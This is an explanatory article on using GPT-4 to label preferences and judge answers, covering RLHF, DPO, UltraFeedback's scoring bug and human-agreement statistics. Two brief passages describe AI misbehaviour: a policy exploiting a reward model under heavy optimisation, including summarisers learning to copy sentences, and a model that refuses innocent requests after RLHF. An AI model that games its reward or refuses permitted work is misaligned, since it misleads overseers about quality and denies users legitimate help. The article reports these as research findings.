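# GPT-4 as a preference labeller and as a judge and corrector of its own answers

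## Preference labels and the proposal to take them from GPT-4

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Companies that build chat assistants such as ChatGPT collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to train their language models to produce more of the preferred kind of answer. At first the labels came mostly from people paid to compare pairs of answers. In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (April 2023), five Microsoft researchers, Peng, Li and colleagues, instead took them from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before. They said they trusted GPT-4 because it judges answers accurately and finds and fixes its own mistakes. Whether they were right matters well beyond their project, because a model trained on preference labels also learns the errors in them.

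### Why developers pay for comparisons

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. This makes it fluent, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this objective is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness and safety. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper in this line of research, describes such tasks as "defined only by human judgment", so the only way to find out whether a result is good is to ask someone.

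One could ask people to write good answers for the model to imitate, and developers do. But Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the usual reason for also asking for comparisons, which is that judging is easier than writing. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a 2026 course on the book, illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, and few readers could write a better one on demand, yet most will have a favourite. (Where a task does have a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program with tests, developers can train against the check and need no preferences at all.)

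In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted a model to write summaries of Reddit posts that they themselves would judge good, but they did not have time to compare as many summaries as training required. They paid contractors to do it instead. The researchers trained these labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring how often the labellers agreed with them. The labellers made 64,832 comparisons, which took "thousands of labeler hours".

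Even careful labellers disagree a good deal. In that project, labellers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, while the researchers matched each other only 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues, who used about 40 contractors and a much wider range of prompts, report that their labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so these figures are the benchmark for any model's agreement rate. A model that agrees with people on three-quarters of comparisons does about as well as another person would.

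### From labels to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues used their labels to train GPT-3, a model that only continued text, to follow instructions. The result was InstructGPT, and their method became the standard one.

They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the model to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 preference labels. They used these labels to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as the answer's score.

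Nobody tells the reward model what the number should be. The labels hold only an order, and the link between an order and a score comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another according to the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labels it has seen as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the pairs:

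loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Here "better" and "worse" mean better and worse according to the label, and the logarithm is the natural one. Some values:

| Score gap (better − worse) | Probability given to the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Once the preferred answer is far enough ahead, the loss is close to zero and the pair has little effect on training. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

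The same arithmetic shows the effect of bad labels. If 73 out of 100 labellers prefer answer A and the other 27 prefer B, the loss is lowest at a gap of about +1, with A still ranked higher. Random mistakes shrink the gaps without reversing the order, as long as most labels are right, and more data helps to average them out. But if the labeller makes a consistent mistake, such as always picking the longer answer, the reward model learns to treat length as quality, and more labels from the same source reinforce that error.

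In the last step the model being trained, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, for proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy towards answers that score well. This step needs prompts but no new labels. The quantity to maximise is the score minus a penalty:

reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

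Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives that answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability the model gave it after supervised fine-tuning. If the policy becomes twenty times as likely to write an answer, the logarithm is about 3, so with a β of 0.1, for example, the answer must score 0.3 points higher to offset the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model learned to score.

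The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates its labellers' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues gradually weakened the penalty and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation, but with heavier optimisation they became worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Models trained this way also learn from flaws in the labels. The models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* learned from 60,000 comparisons to copy whole sentences from the text they were supposed to summarise. The labellers rated the results highly, perhaps because they relied on simple rules of thumb that copying satisfied.

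The method still worked. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. When a model supplies the labels or scores instead of people, it is called RLAIF, with "AI" in place of "human", a term from Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular shortcut, DPO, that needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which compares the policy with a fixed starting model. Training on the labels then directly raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

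Reward models and DPO both train on a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer. They fit labels from a careful expert, an inattentive contractor or a language model equally readily.

### What Peng and colleagues did

That left price as the obvious reason to switch. Lambert's textbook estimates that a human preference label costs between $1 and more than $10, and a model's label less than one cent. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons would cost between $100,000 and more than $1 million from people, and less than $1,000 from a model. The number of labels needed also adds to the cost, since Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%.

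In early 2023, the cost of labelling comparisons was hardest on groups outside the big companies. Several groups had just released open chat models, including Vicuna, Dolly and Stanford's Alpaca. Peng and colleagues observed that none of these projects used RLHF, and attributed this to the labelling cost. They proposed using GPT-4's labels instead.

Most of their paper is about supervised fine-tuning. They had GPT-4 answer the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca dataset, then trained LLaMA, an open model from Meta, to imitate the answers. They also produced comparison data by collecting answers from GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML, a weaker open model, and asking GPT-4 to rate each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 was therefore rating its own answers alongside those of two less capable models.

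Peng and colleagues then turned the scores into pairs. Three answers to a prompt make three pairs, and in each pair the answer with the higher score counts as better. They released the data for non-commercial research in the repository *GPT-4-LLM* (2023), where each entry holds a prompt, a higher-ranked answer and a lower-ranked answer. The entries don't record the size of the difference, so a 9 against a 2 becomes the same kind of label as an 8 against a 7. They do not explain how they handled ties, which must be fairly common on a ten-point scale.

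On these pairs they trained a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, built on Meta's OPT. The loss was the Bradley–Terry loss given above. (The formula as printed lacks the minus sign. Minimising it literally would teach the reward model to rank every pair backwards, so this is surely a slip in the write-up.)

Peng and colleagues ran one check on whether the labels carried useful information. They gave 80 questions from the Vicuna project to their fine-tuned LLaMA and generated five answers to each. The reward model ranked the five answers to each question, and the answers were grouped by rank into five sets of 80. GPT-4 then scored each set against ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, and again against GPT-4's own. Both evaluations put the five sets in the same order as the reward model had. The paper calls this "the ChatGPT and GPT-4 evaluation", but the project page for *Instruction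 Tuning with GPT-4* makes clear that GPT-4 did the grading and that ChatGPT only supplied answers for comparison.

All five answers came from the same fine-tuned LLaMA, so the reward model could not succeed just by recognising GPT-4's style and preferring it to OPT-IML's. It had learned finer distinctions from the labels, and these carried over to new questions. But GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the grades used in the check. Agreement between the reward model and GPT-4 therefore shows that a small model can learn to imitate GPT-4's scoring, but is very little evidence that the scoring is good. If GPT-4 had favoured long or confident answers, the reward model would have learned the same preference and the two would have agreed just as well.

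No person checked the labels. In the paper's human evaluation, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the LLaMA model trained on GPT-4's answers with Alpaca, which was trained on GPT-3.5's, on 252 instructions. They found the GPT-4-trained model more helpful in 54% of cases and Alpaca more helpful in 20%. On honesty and harmlessness, most votes were ties, with Alpaca slightly ahead. This evaluation tested GPT-4's answers as training examples, not its preference labels, because neither model was trained on the comparison data.

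Peng and colleagues also did not run any reinforcement learning. They used the reward model only to sort finished answers and left training a policy against it as a next step. That is a large gap, because the scores from Stiennon and colleagues' reward model stopped tracking human preferences under heavy optimisation. A reward model can sort five ordinary answers sensibly and still give high scores to the strange ones that a policy finds when it trains against the model. Peng and colleagues described their preliminary release as work in progress, and it is fairer to read it as a proposal with a dataset than as a test of the idea.

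### Two claims in one sentence

The case for the labels therefore depended more on one sentence of justification than on the experiment. In that sentence, Peng and colleagues cited four recent papers as evidence that GPT-4 can find and repair errors in its own work and can tell reliably how good an answer is. This conflates two abilities, since a model can have one without the other.

A preference labeller must accurately judge which of two answers is better. "Accurate" can mean that GPT-4 chooses the answer people would choose, or that it chooses the answer that is in fact right. Agreement with people is the only standard that makes sense for the goldfish poems, but for arithmetic what counts is correctness. A labeller that shares people's weakness for fluent, confident prose could agree with them often and still choose many wrong answers.

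Self-correction requires more than comparing two answers. The model sees only its own answer, with no alternative to show what a better one would look like. It has to notice an error, locate it, and write a replacement without spoiling the parts that were right. It also has to leave a correct answer alone, which it may not do after being told to look for mistakes. A model might rank pairs very well and still fail at self-correction. A model that reliably fixes its own arithmetic could also be a poor labeller of essays, if it prefers whichever essay is longer.

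## How a language model is made to produce preference labels

GPT-4 takes in text and writes text, so a developer who wants preference labels from it has to put each comparison into a prompt and then turn the reply into a label. There are several ways to do each step, and the same model can give different labels for the same pair of answers depending on the method.

### Comparing, scoring and checking

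The most direct method is to show the model two answers and ask which is better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used it in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, with PaLM 2, a family of Google models, as the labeller. Their prompt for summaries of Reddit posts starts with instructions, sometimes adds a few solved examples, and then gives the post and two candidate summaries. It ends with "Preferred Summary=", which the model completes with a 1 or a 2. The short instructions only tell the model to "output 1 or 2 to indicate which summary is better". The long ones define coherence, accuracy and coverage, as a handbook for human labellers would.

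The researchers also tried asking the model to explain which summary was better, then pasting the explanation into the prompt before asking for the number. Combining this with long instructions raised agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 78.0%. Adding eight solved examples, however, cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%, and averaging the verdicts from 16 randomly sampled explanations was worse than using a single one. Nobody has a good account of why, so a developer has to test a labelling prompt against some human labels before relying on it.

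Peng and colleagues used a different method, single-answer scoring, with ratings from 1 to 10. This takes fewer calls to the model when there are many answers. Comparing four answers in pairs takes six prompts, or twelve if each pair appears in both orders, while scoring each answer separately takes only four. But whole-number scores often tie, and the model's standard can drift from one call to the next.

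Lee and colleagues break the ties by averaging the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. These probabilities are available because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it writes one. If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the answer scores 7.1. It beats an answer that scores 6.8, even though the model would most likely have written "7" for both.

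They used these scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, without a reward model. This avoids the problem of a reward model becoming less accurate as the policy's answers change. But the labeller has to run throughout training, so they used their smallest model to save computation. A much larger labeller is practical when it only has to label a dataset once.

Both methods can also include a reference answer, meaning one already known to be correct. The model then has to check whether an answer matches the reference, which is usually easier than working out the solution. This helps only when a reference exists, as it would for a question about the boiling point of ethanol but not for the goldfish poems.

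### Soft labels and swapped order

A reply of "1" doesn't show how close the choice was. Lee and colleagues therefore used the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", rescaled to add up to one, instead of the reply. This gives a soft label, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other, where a hard label would be 1 and 0.

They also gave the model every pair twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, because language models tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt. If the model gives answer A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.50 when A comes second, the averaged label is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B.

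The reward model then trains on that label. If p = σ(r_A − r_B) is the Bradley–Terry probability that A is better, the loss is the cross-entropy between the label and p:

loss = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

With a hard label for A, the second term disappears and the loss is −log p, as in ordinary reward-model training. The two behave quite differently once A is ahead:

| Score gap (r_A − r_B) | p | Loss with hard label (1 / 0) | Loss with soft label (0.6 / 0.4) |
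|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| +0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| +3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, where p equals the label, and rises beyond that. A reward model that scored A three points higher would have a loss of 1.25 on this pair, and training would narrow the gap. The reward model therefore learns larger score differences for more confident comparisons.

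Swapping the order is most useful when the model chooses almost entirely by position. If it gives the first answer a probability of 0.9 in both orders, answer A gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, for an average of 0.5. The pair then trains the reward model to score the two answers equally. That may be wrong, but it is much less harmful than a confident label that depends on which answer came first. Swapping does not remove other biases. A labeller with a length bias, for example, will favour the longer answer in both orders, so the average will keep the bias.

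### UltraFeedback and its misplaced tens

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used the same idea as Peng and colleagues to build a much bigger dataset, which became a standard source of preference labels for open models.

UltraFeedback took 63,967 prompts from six public collections and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which gave about 256,000 answers. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca. It included several sizes of the same model family so that similar writing styles would appear at different levels of quality, and a reward model could not just learn that one style is better.

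GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer expresses doubt where it should) and helpfulness. Its instructions defined each score, and it had to explain its scores in writing. It saw all four answers to a prompt at once, which should keep its standard the same across them. For some prompts, it also had reference answers to help it judge honesty.

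In separate calls, GPT-4 also read each answer on its own, wrote advice on how to improve it, and gave it an overall score out of 10. Each answer therefore had four aspect scores and an overall score, and users of the data had to decide which kind to turn into preference labels.

Most chose the overall score. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, published a "binarized" version with one pair of answers per prompt. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that the answer with the highest overall score became the "chosen" one and a random one of the other three became the "rejected" one. Hugging Face used this version, which has about 61,100 training pairs, to train Zephyr, a popular open chat model.

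In November 2023 the data company Argilla sorted the chosen answers by score and read the ones at the top. Many were very bad and had an overall score of 10, even though the critique GPT-4 had written alongside the score was scathing. Argilla found hundreds of such cases by hand and soon narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

An Argilla developer explained the error in a bug report (dvsrepo (2023), *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*; the typo is in the original). Answers with the lowest scores, 1 or less, had been recorded with high ones, such as 10, 8.0 or 7.5. The report does not identify the faulty code, but a rule that multiplies small scores by ten would produce those numbers. Such a rule, perhaps written to convert 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 into 8 out of 10, would also turn a genuine 1 out of 10 into a perfect score. The developer proposed dividing the affected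 scores by ten, which fits this guess. GPT-4 had apparently judged these answers correctly, and the error arose when software processed its replies.

The binarized version made the damage worse. A wrong score in the middle of the range might not change any label, but a wrong 10 is almost certain to be the highest of the four scores, so the worst answer to a prompt became the example of a good one. Only about 2,000 of the 61,100 labels (3%) were bad, but the errors were systematic and favoured answers that were empty or ignored the question.

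Cleaning up the critiques with another model was difficult. A second developer used a sentiment classifier to find the negative ones. In one critique, GPT-4 wrote that a model had "provided no output" when asked to act as a bank's customer service chatbot. The classifier rated this critique as positive with 99% confidence, presumably because GPT-4 had phrased it so politely.

Argilla's temporary solution was to ignore the overall scores and average the four aspect scores. This changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. Errors in 3% of the data cannot explain a change that large, so most of it must come from the difference between asking for an overall score and asking for aspect scores. Ties probably account for a good part of the change. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out that GPT-4 often gave several answers the same score. When answers tie for the top score, the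 choice of the best one is arbitrary. GPT-4 scored the same answers in both cases, so a claim that "GPT-4 prefers" one of them means little without the prompt and the scoring rule.

Cui and colleagues argue that the aspect scores are better. They trained one reward model on each kind of score, mixed with the same human-labelled data, and tested both on human comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering project. The model trained with aspect scores picked the human choice 65.2% of the time, and the one trained with overall scores 62.0%. They suggest that separate aspects are easier to judge and that seeing all four answers together keeps the scores consistent. The misplaced tens could also explain some of the gap, if the overall scores used in this test contained them.

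Averaging can rate a very helpful falsehood as highly as a decent, accurate answer, though few people would call them equally good. An answer that scores 5 on three aspects and 1 on truthfulness averages 4, the same as an answer that scores 4 on everything. *Helpful or Safe?*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, makes a similar point about the binarized labels. Where helpfulness and safety conflict, a single label has to favour one of them, and whoever designs the rule makes that choice for everyone who trains on the data. Many people train on these labels, and *PLC-DPO* (2026), a study of training on unreliable preferences, still uses them unchanged.

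### Labels from written principles

UltraFeedback's written standards specify what the labeller should value. Anthropic had already gone further in its 2022 paper on Constitutional AI by putting the developers' values into a short list of principles, the "constitution", and having a model apply them.

The method has two stages, and only the second produces preference labels. The first stage starts with a model trained with RLHF to be helpful, even with harmful requests. The researchers give it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then have it criticise each answer against a randomly chosen principle and write a revision. They can repeat this several times with different principles. Supervised fine-tuning on the revised answers gives a less harmful model, which leaves less to correct in the later reinforcement learning.

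In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A labeller model is given the prompt, one of the principles and both answers as options (A) and (B), and the probabilities it assigns to the two letters become a soft label, much as in Lee and colleagues' later work. Anthropic also tried having the labeller reason first. The labeller usually ended its reasoning by naming the better answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the researchers got better results when they limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. In the table above, labels in that range correspond to a gap of at most 0.41.

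The original Constitutional AI paper, often cited as proof that a model can replace human labellers, used AI preference labels only for harmlessness. For helpfulness, Anthropic kept using human comparisons, and it trained its reward model on both. Lee and colleagues note that the paper never directly compared human with AI feedback.

The method's main attraction is that anyone can read the principles, whereas the values of 40 contractors are spread over tens of thousands of separate choices. But when a principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the labels still depend on what the model counts as harm, and reading the constitution will not reveal any oddities in that.

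### How OpenAI used GPT-4 to train GPT-4

OpenAI had used GPT-4 as a labeller before Peng and colleagues proposed doing so. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 went through RLHF but withholds the details of the training data and method. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a companion document about safety, gives more detail. People supplied the main data, the example answers and the rankings, as they had for InstructGPT. OpenAI then added signals from GPT-4 itself in two places.

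The first concerned hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. OpenAI treated two kinds separately. In an "open-domain" hallucination, the model gets a fact about the world wrong. In a "closed-domain" one, it works from a given text and adds something that isn't there, such as a budget figure in the summary of a meeting where nobody mentioned a budget. For the closed-domain kind, GPT-4 produced comparison data as follows:

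1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 reads the prompt and the answer and lists all the hallucinations. If it finds none, the process moves on.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the answer without the hallucinations on its list.
4. GPT-4 checks the new answer in the same way. If it finds nothing, the old and new answers become a pair, with the new one as the better answer. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

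These pairs went into the reward model's training data together with the human rankings. The procedure relies on both abilities that Peng and colleagues claimed for GPT-4, and no person has to look at the pairs.

The loop can go wrong in two ways. If GPT-4 overlooks an invented detail in step 4, an answer with a hallucination becomes the preferred one. If it flags a true statement in step 2, the reward model learns to prefer answers that omit the statement. The first error is less serious than it looks, because the new answer only has to be better than the old one for the preference label to be right, and removing two of three invented details is enough. Having the source text in the prompt also helps, because GPT-4 can check the answer against it instead of relying on memory. We therefore learn little from the procedure about whether GPT-4 can spot its errors without such a text.

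OpenAI reports that its work on hallucinations raised accuracy to around 60%, from 30% for an earlier version. That increase reflects all of its measures together, which for open-domain hallucinations also included collecting ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and additional labelled comparisons. The test OpenAI names, TruthfulQA, consists of questions about common misconceptions with no source text, so it is closer to the open-domain problem. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the GPT-4-generated pairs helped, and they may have contributed a lot or almost nothing.

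The second signal from GPT-4 was about when to refuse. After ordinary RLHF, the model still helped with some harmful requests and refused some innocent ones. OpenAI added what it calls rule-based reward models, which are GPT-4 given a rubric written by people, with no training on preferences. GPT-4 sorts each answer into a category, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. The model being trained gets extra reward for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for not refusing prompts known to be safe.

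The published example of a rubric is surprisingly detailed, with 18 options from A to R. Option A covers only a short apology and a statement of inability, with no reasons and no mention of safety, laws or policies. A refusal that includes reasons falls under a different letter. GPT-4 must write the letter before explaining it, so the explanation cannot improve the choice, whereas the reasoning in Lee and colleagues' prompts can.

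Classifying a reply with a rubric is a narrower task than choosing the better of two answers. Whether a reply contains an apology is close to a matter of fact, and people have already decided which category deserves a reward. The remaining difficulty is balancing the rubric against the ordinary reward model, which may give higher scores to the answers that the rubric penalises. OpenAI says it rewrote some conflicting training data and calculated how much weight the rubric needed to outweigh the reward model.

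OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a later version of the technique. In this version, as The Decoder explains in a news report on the work, a model grades an answer against many small rules, and a linear formula combines the grades. With φ₁, φ₂ and so on as the grades and w₁, w₂ and so on as their weights, the total is:

reward = r_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

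Here r_helpful comes from a reward model for helpfulness only. OpenAI fits the weights on a small set of prompts for which it knows the ideal type of response. Like Constitutional AI, this method uses a separate signal for helpfulness and written rules for safety. It works less well for subjective qualities, because nobody can write down rules for them.

### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues worked out the price of a GPT-4 label at 2023 rates. OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. A summary comparison took 830 tokens of input and 61 of output for the reasoning, and each pair went through twice because of the swapped order:

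2 × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) ≈ $0.06

The estimate for a human label uses the rates of Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words. The post and the two summaries came to 304 words, so one label would cost about $0.67. Labelling the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected would have cost roughly $43,000 with people at this rate, and $3,900 with GPT-4.

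Model labels have become cheaper since then. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, costs half as much as GPT-4 Turbo, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. By Lambert's 2025 estimates, a human label costs at least 100 times as much as a model label, up from about 11 times in Lee and colleagues' calculation. Cheaper models explain only part of that difference, because Lee and colleagues priced a quick classification task at crowd-work rates and left out the cost of training labellers or hiring experts.

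At these prices, a developer can afford to ask about every pair in both orders, request a rationale each time and score four aspects separately, which would be very expensive with human labellers. Lee and colleagues' estimate also leaves out the cost of setting up the labelling. For a dataset like UltraFeedback, that cost should include paying someone to read a few hundred of the labels, starting with the scores of 10.

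## Agreement between model labels and human labels

The usual argument for using a model to label preferences is that it mostly chooses the same answers people do. To test this, researchers have people and the model label the same pairs of answers, then calculate the share of pairs on which they match, called the agreement rate. This doesn't require a known right answer, so it works for poems as well as factual questions, but the rate is easy to misinterpret.

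### Correcting for chance

Some matches are luck. Two labellers who choose at random agree on half of all pairs, or on a third of them if they can also call a tie. The standard correction is:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A result of 0 means the labellers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. An agreement rate of 66% gives a result of 0.32 with two options and 0.49 with three, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of options.

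These chance levels assume that labellers use all the options equally often. Cohen's kappa, a common form of the correction, instead calculates chance agreement from how often each labeller chose each option. Suppose two labellers know which answer came from the newer model, and each picks it 80% of the time without reading either answer. They will agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and their kappa will be zero.

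### The MT-Bench study

The most frequently cited figure for GPT-4, "over 80% agreement", comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding, each with a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training.

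The researchers then recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

| Turn | Labellers | With ties (chance 33%) | Corrected | Without ties (chance 50%) | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
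| First | GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.70 |
| First | Two people | 63% | 0.45 | 81% | 0.62 |
| Second | GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Second | Two people | 67% | 0.51 | 82% | 0.64 |

The 80% figure covers only the comparisons in which neither side called a tie. Leaving out ties cut the first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and people by 36%, from 1,343 to 859, and the other rows by about a third. The excluded comparisons were mostly hard cases, where a person saw no clear winner or GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. With ties included, agreement between GPT-4 and people is three points higher than agreement between two people on first turns and one point lower on second turns. Neither gap is strong evidence of a difference, because there were only about 700 comparisons between two people on each turn.

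Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look good. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one. With ties, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 64% of the time, GPT-3.5 54% and Claude v1 53%. Without ties, the three scored 87%, 83% and 84%. GPT-3.5 and Claude had lost about half of their comparisons by then, and GPT-4 a little over a third. A judge that contradicts itself on every difficult pair is left with a record made up of easy ones. (A developer may still want to discard such labels before training. The rest will be more accurate, but the dataset will have few close comparisons in it.)

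Agreement also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of decided votes when two models were close in quality, and on nearly 100% when one was much better. The 85% average therefore reflects a set of models that ranged from GPT-4 to one with no chat training. When preference labels are collected for training, both answers tend to come from the model being trained, so they are often closer in quality. For most labelling projects, 70% is probably a better guide than 85%.

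The paper that introduced DPO found the same pattern in a smaller study, in which volunteers and GPT-4 compared summaries of Reddit posts. When one system was clearly worse, two people agreed 87% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people about 85% of the time. When the systems were close, two people agreed 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 67% or 70% of the time, depending on its prompt.

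### Why GPT-4 can agree with people more than they agree with each other

On first turns, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. The way agreement is calculated can produce this result even if GPT-4 judges no better than a person does.

Suppose every pair has one answer that most people prefer, and each person picks it 90% of the time. Two people then agree when both pick it or both pick the other answer, which happens 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A labeller that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 90% of the time. This is eight points higher than the agreement between two people because the labeller's choices don't vary randomly. The gap would be the same even if the majority were wrong about every pair.

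Zheng and colleagues point out that a model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other if it votes with the majority. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a model that votes A agrees with two of the three people. They therefore also compared each labeller with the majority of the human votes. On first turns without ties, GPT-4 matched the majority 85% of the time and an individual person matched it 90% of the time. This comparison favours the individual person, since their own vote seems to count towards the majority.

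A better design measures how often the model and a person each agree with a majority that includes neither of them. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *AlpacaFarm*, a project that uses language models to simulate human labellers so that researchers can test training methods cheaply. They selected 16 crowd workers from 34 candidates for agreeing with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. A held-out worker matched the majority of three others 66% of the time. A pool of 13 simulated labellers, built from several models and prompts, matched it 65% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt matched it 68% of the time. Because the workers had to choose one of two answers, chance agreement was 50%, and the figures corrected for chance are only 0.32, 0.30 and 0.36.

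GPT-4 was about as good as one more crowd worker, but its errors were more consistent. Dubois and colleagues also measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. This happened 35% of the time for people and only 10% for GPT-4. GPT-4 disagreed with the human majority on about a third of pairs, and its low variability means that it mostly did so in the same way each time it labelled them. More data would average out the crowd workers' random errors but not GPT-4's consistent ones.

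### What UltraFeedback's human check found

Cui and colleagues also checked GPT-4's labels against people's. Three students compared 400 pairs of answers, 100 from UltraFeedback and the rest from three sets of test prompts. They could call ties, so chance agreement was 33%. GPT-4's labels matched an individual student's 59.7% of the time on average, while pairs of students agreed between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time.

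GPT-4 matched the majority of the three students on 68.6% of pairs. Each student matched the majority of the other two students and GPT-4 on 60% to 63%. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 predicts the group's choice better than an individual member does, at least for these students.

Cui and colleagues used the same votes to see how often their own trained model beat its rivals, and here GPT-4 and the students seem to agree closely. The average win rate was 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to the students. But the separate results tell a different story:

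| Test prompts | Win rate, GPT-4 | Win rate, students |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 46.3% |
| Average | 67.3% | 64.3% |

GPT-4 scored the model 11 points lower than the students did on one set and almost 15 points higher on another, and the two differences largely cancelled out. The human study in the DPO paper has a similar mismatch. People preferred DPO's summaries to those of its rival 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time with a simple prompt and 54% when instructed to penalise unimportant details. With the second prompt, GPT-4 came closer to the human win rate but agreed with people on slightly fewer individual pairs.

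An accurate win rate is enough to tell which of two models is better, but a preference dataset needs correct individual labels because the reward model trains on each of them.

### Judges from 2025

Agreement rates are not obviously higher for later models, although these are far more capable than GPT-4. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on 5,103 votes from Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. Visitors had called about 32% of these comparisons ties, including 11% in which they thought both answers were bad. GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% ties, although its prompt included ties as an option and instructions for when to use them.

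When the visitors picked a winner, GPT-4.1 chose the same answer 66% of the time and the other answer 32% of the time. With ties included, its agreement rate was at most about 48%, compared with GPT-4's 64% on the original Chatbot Arena.

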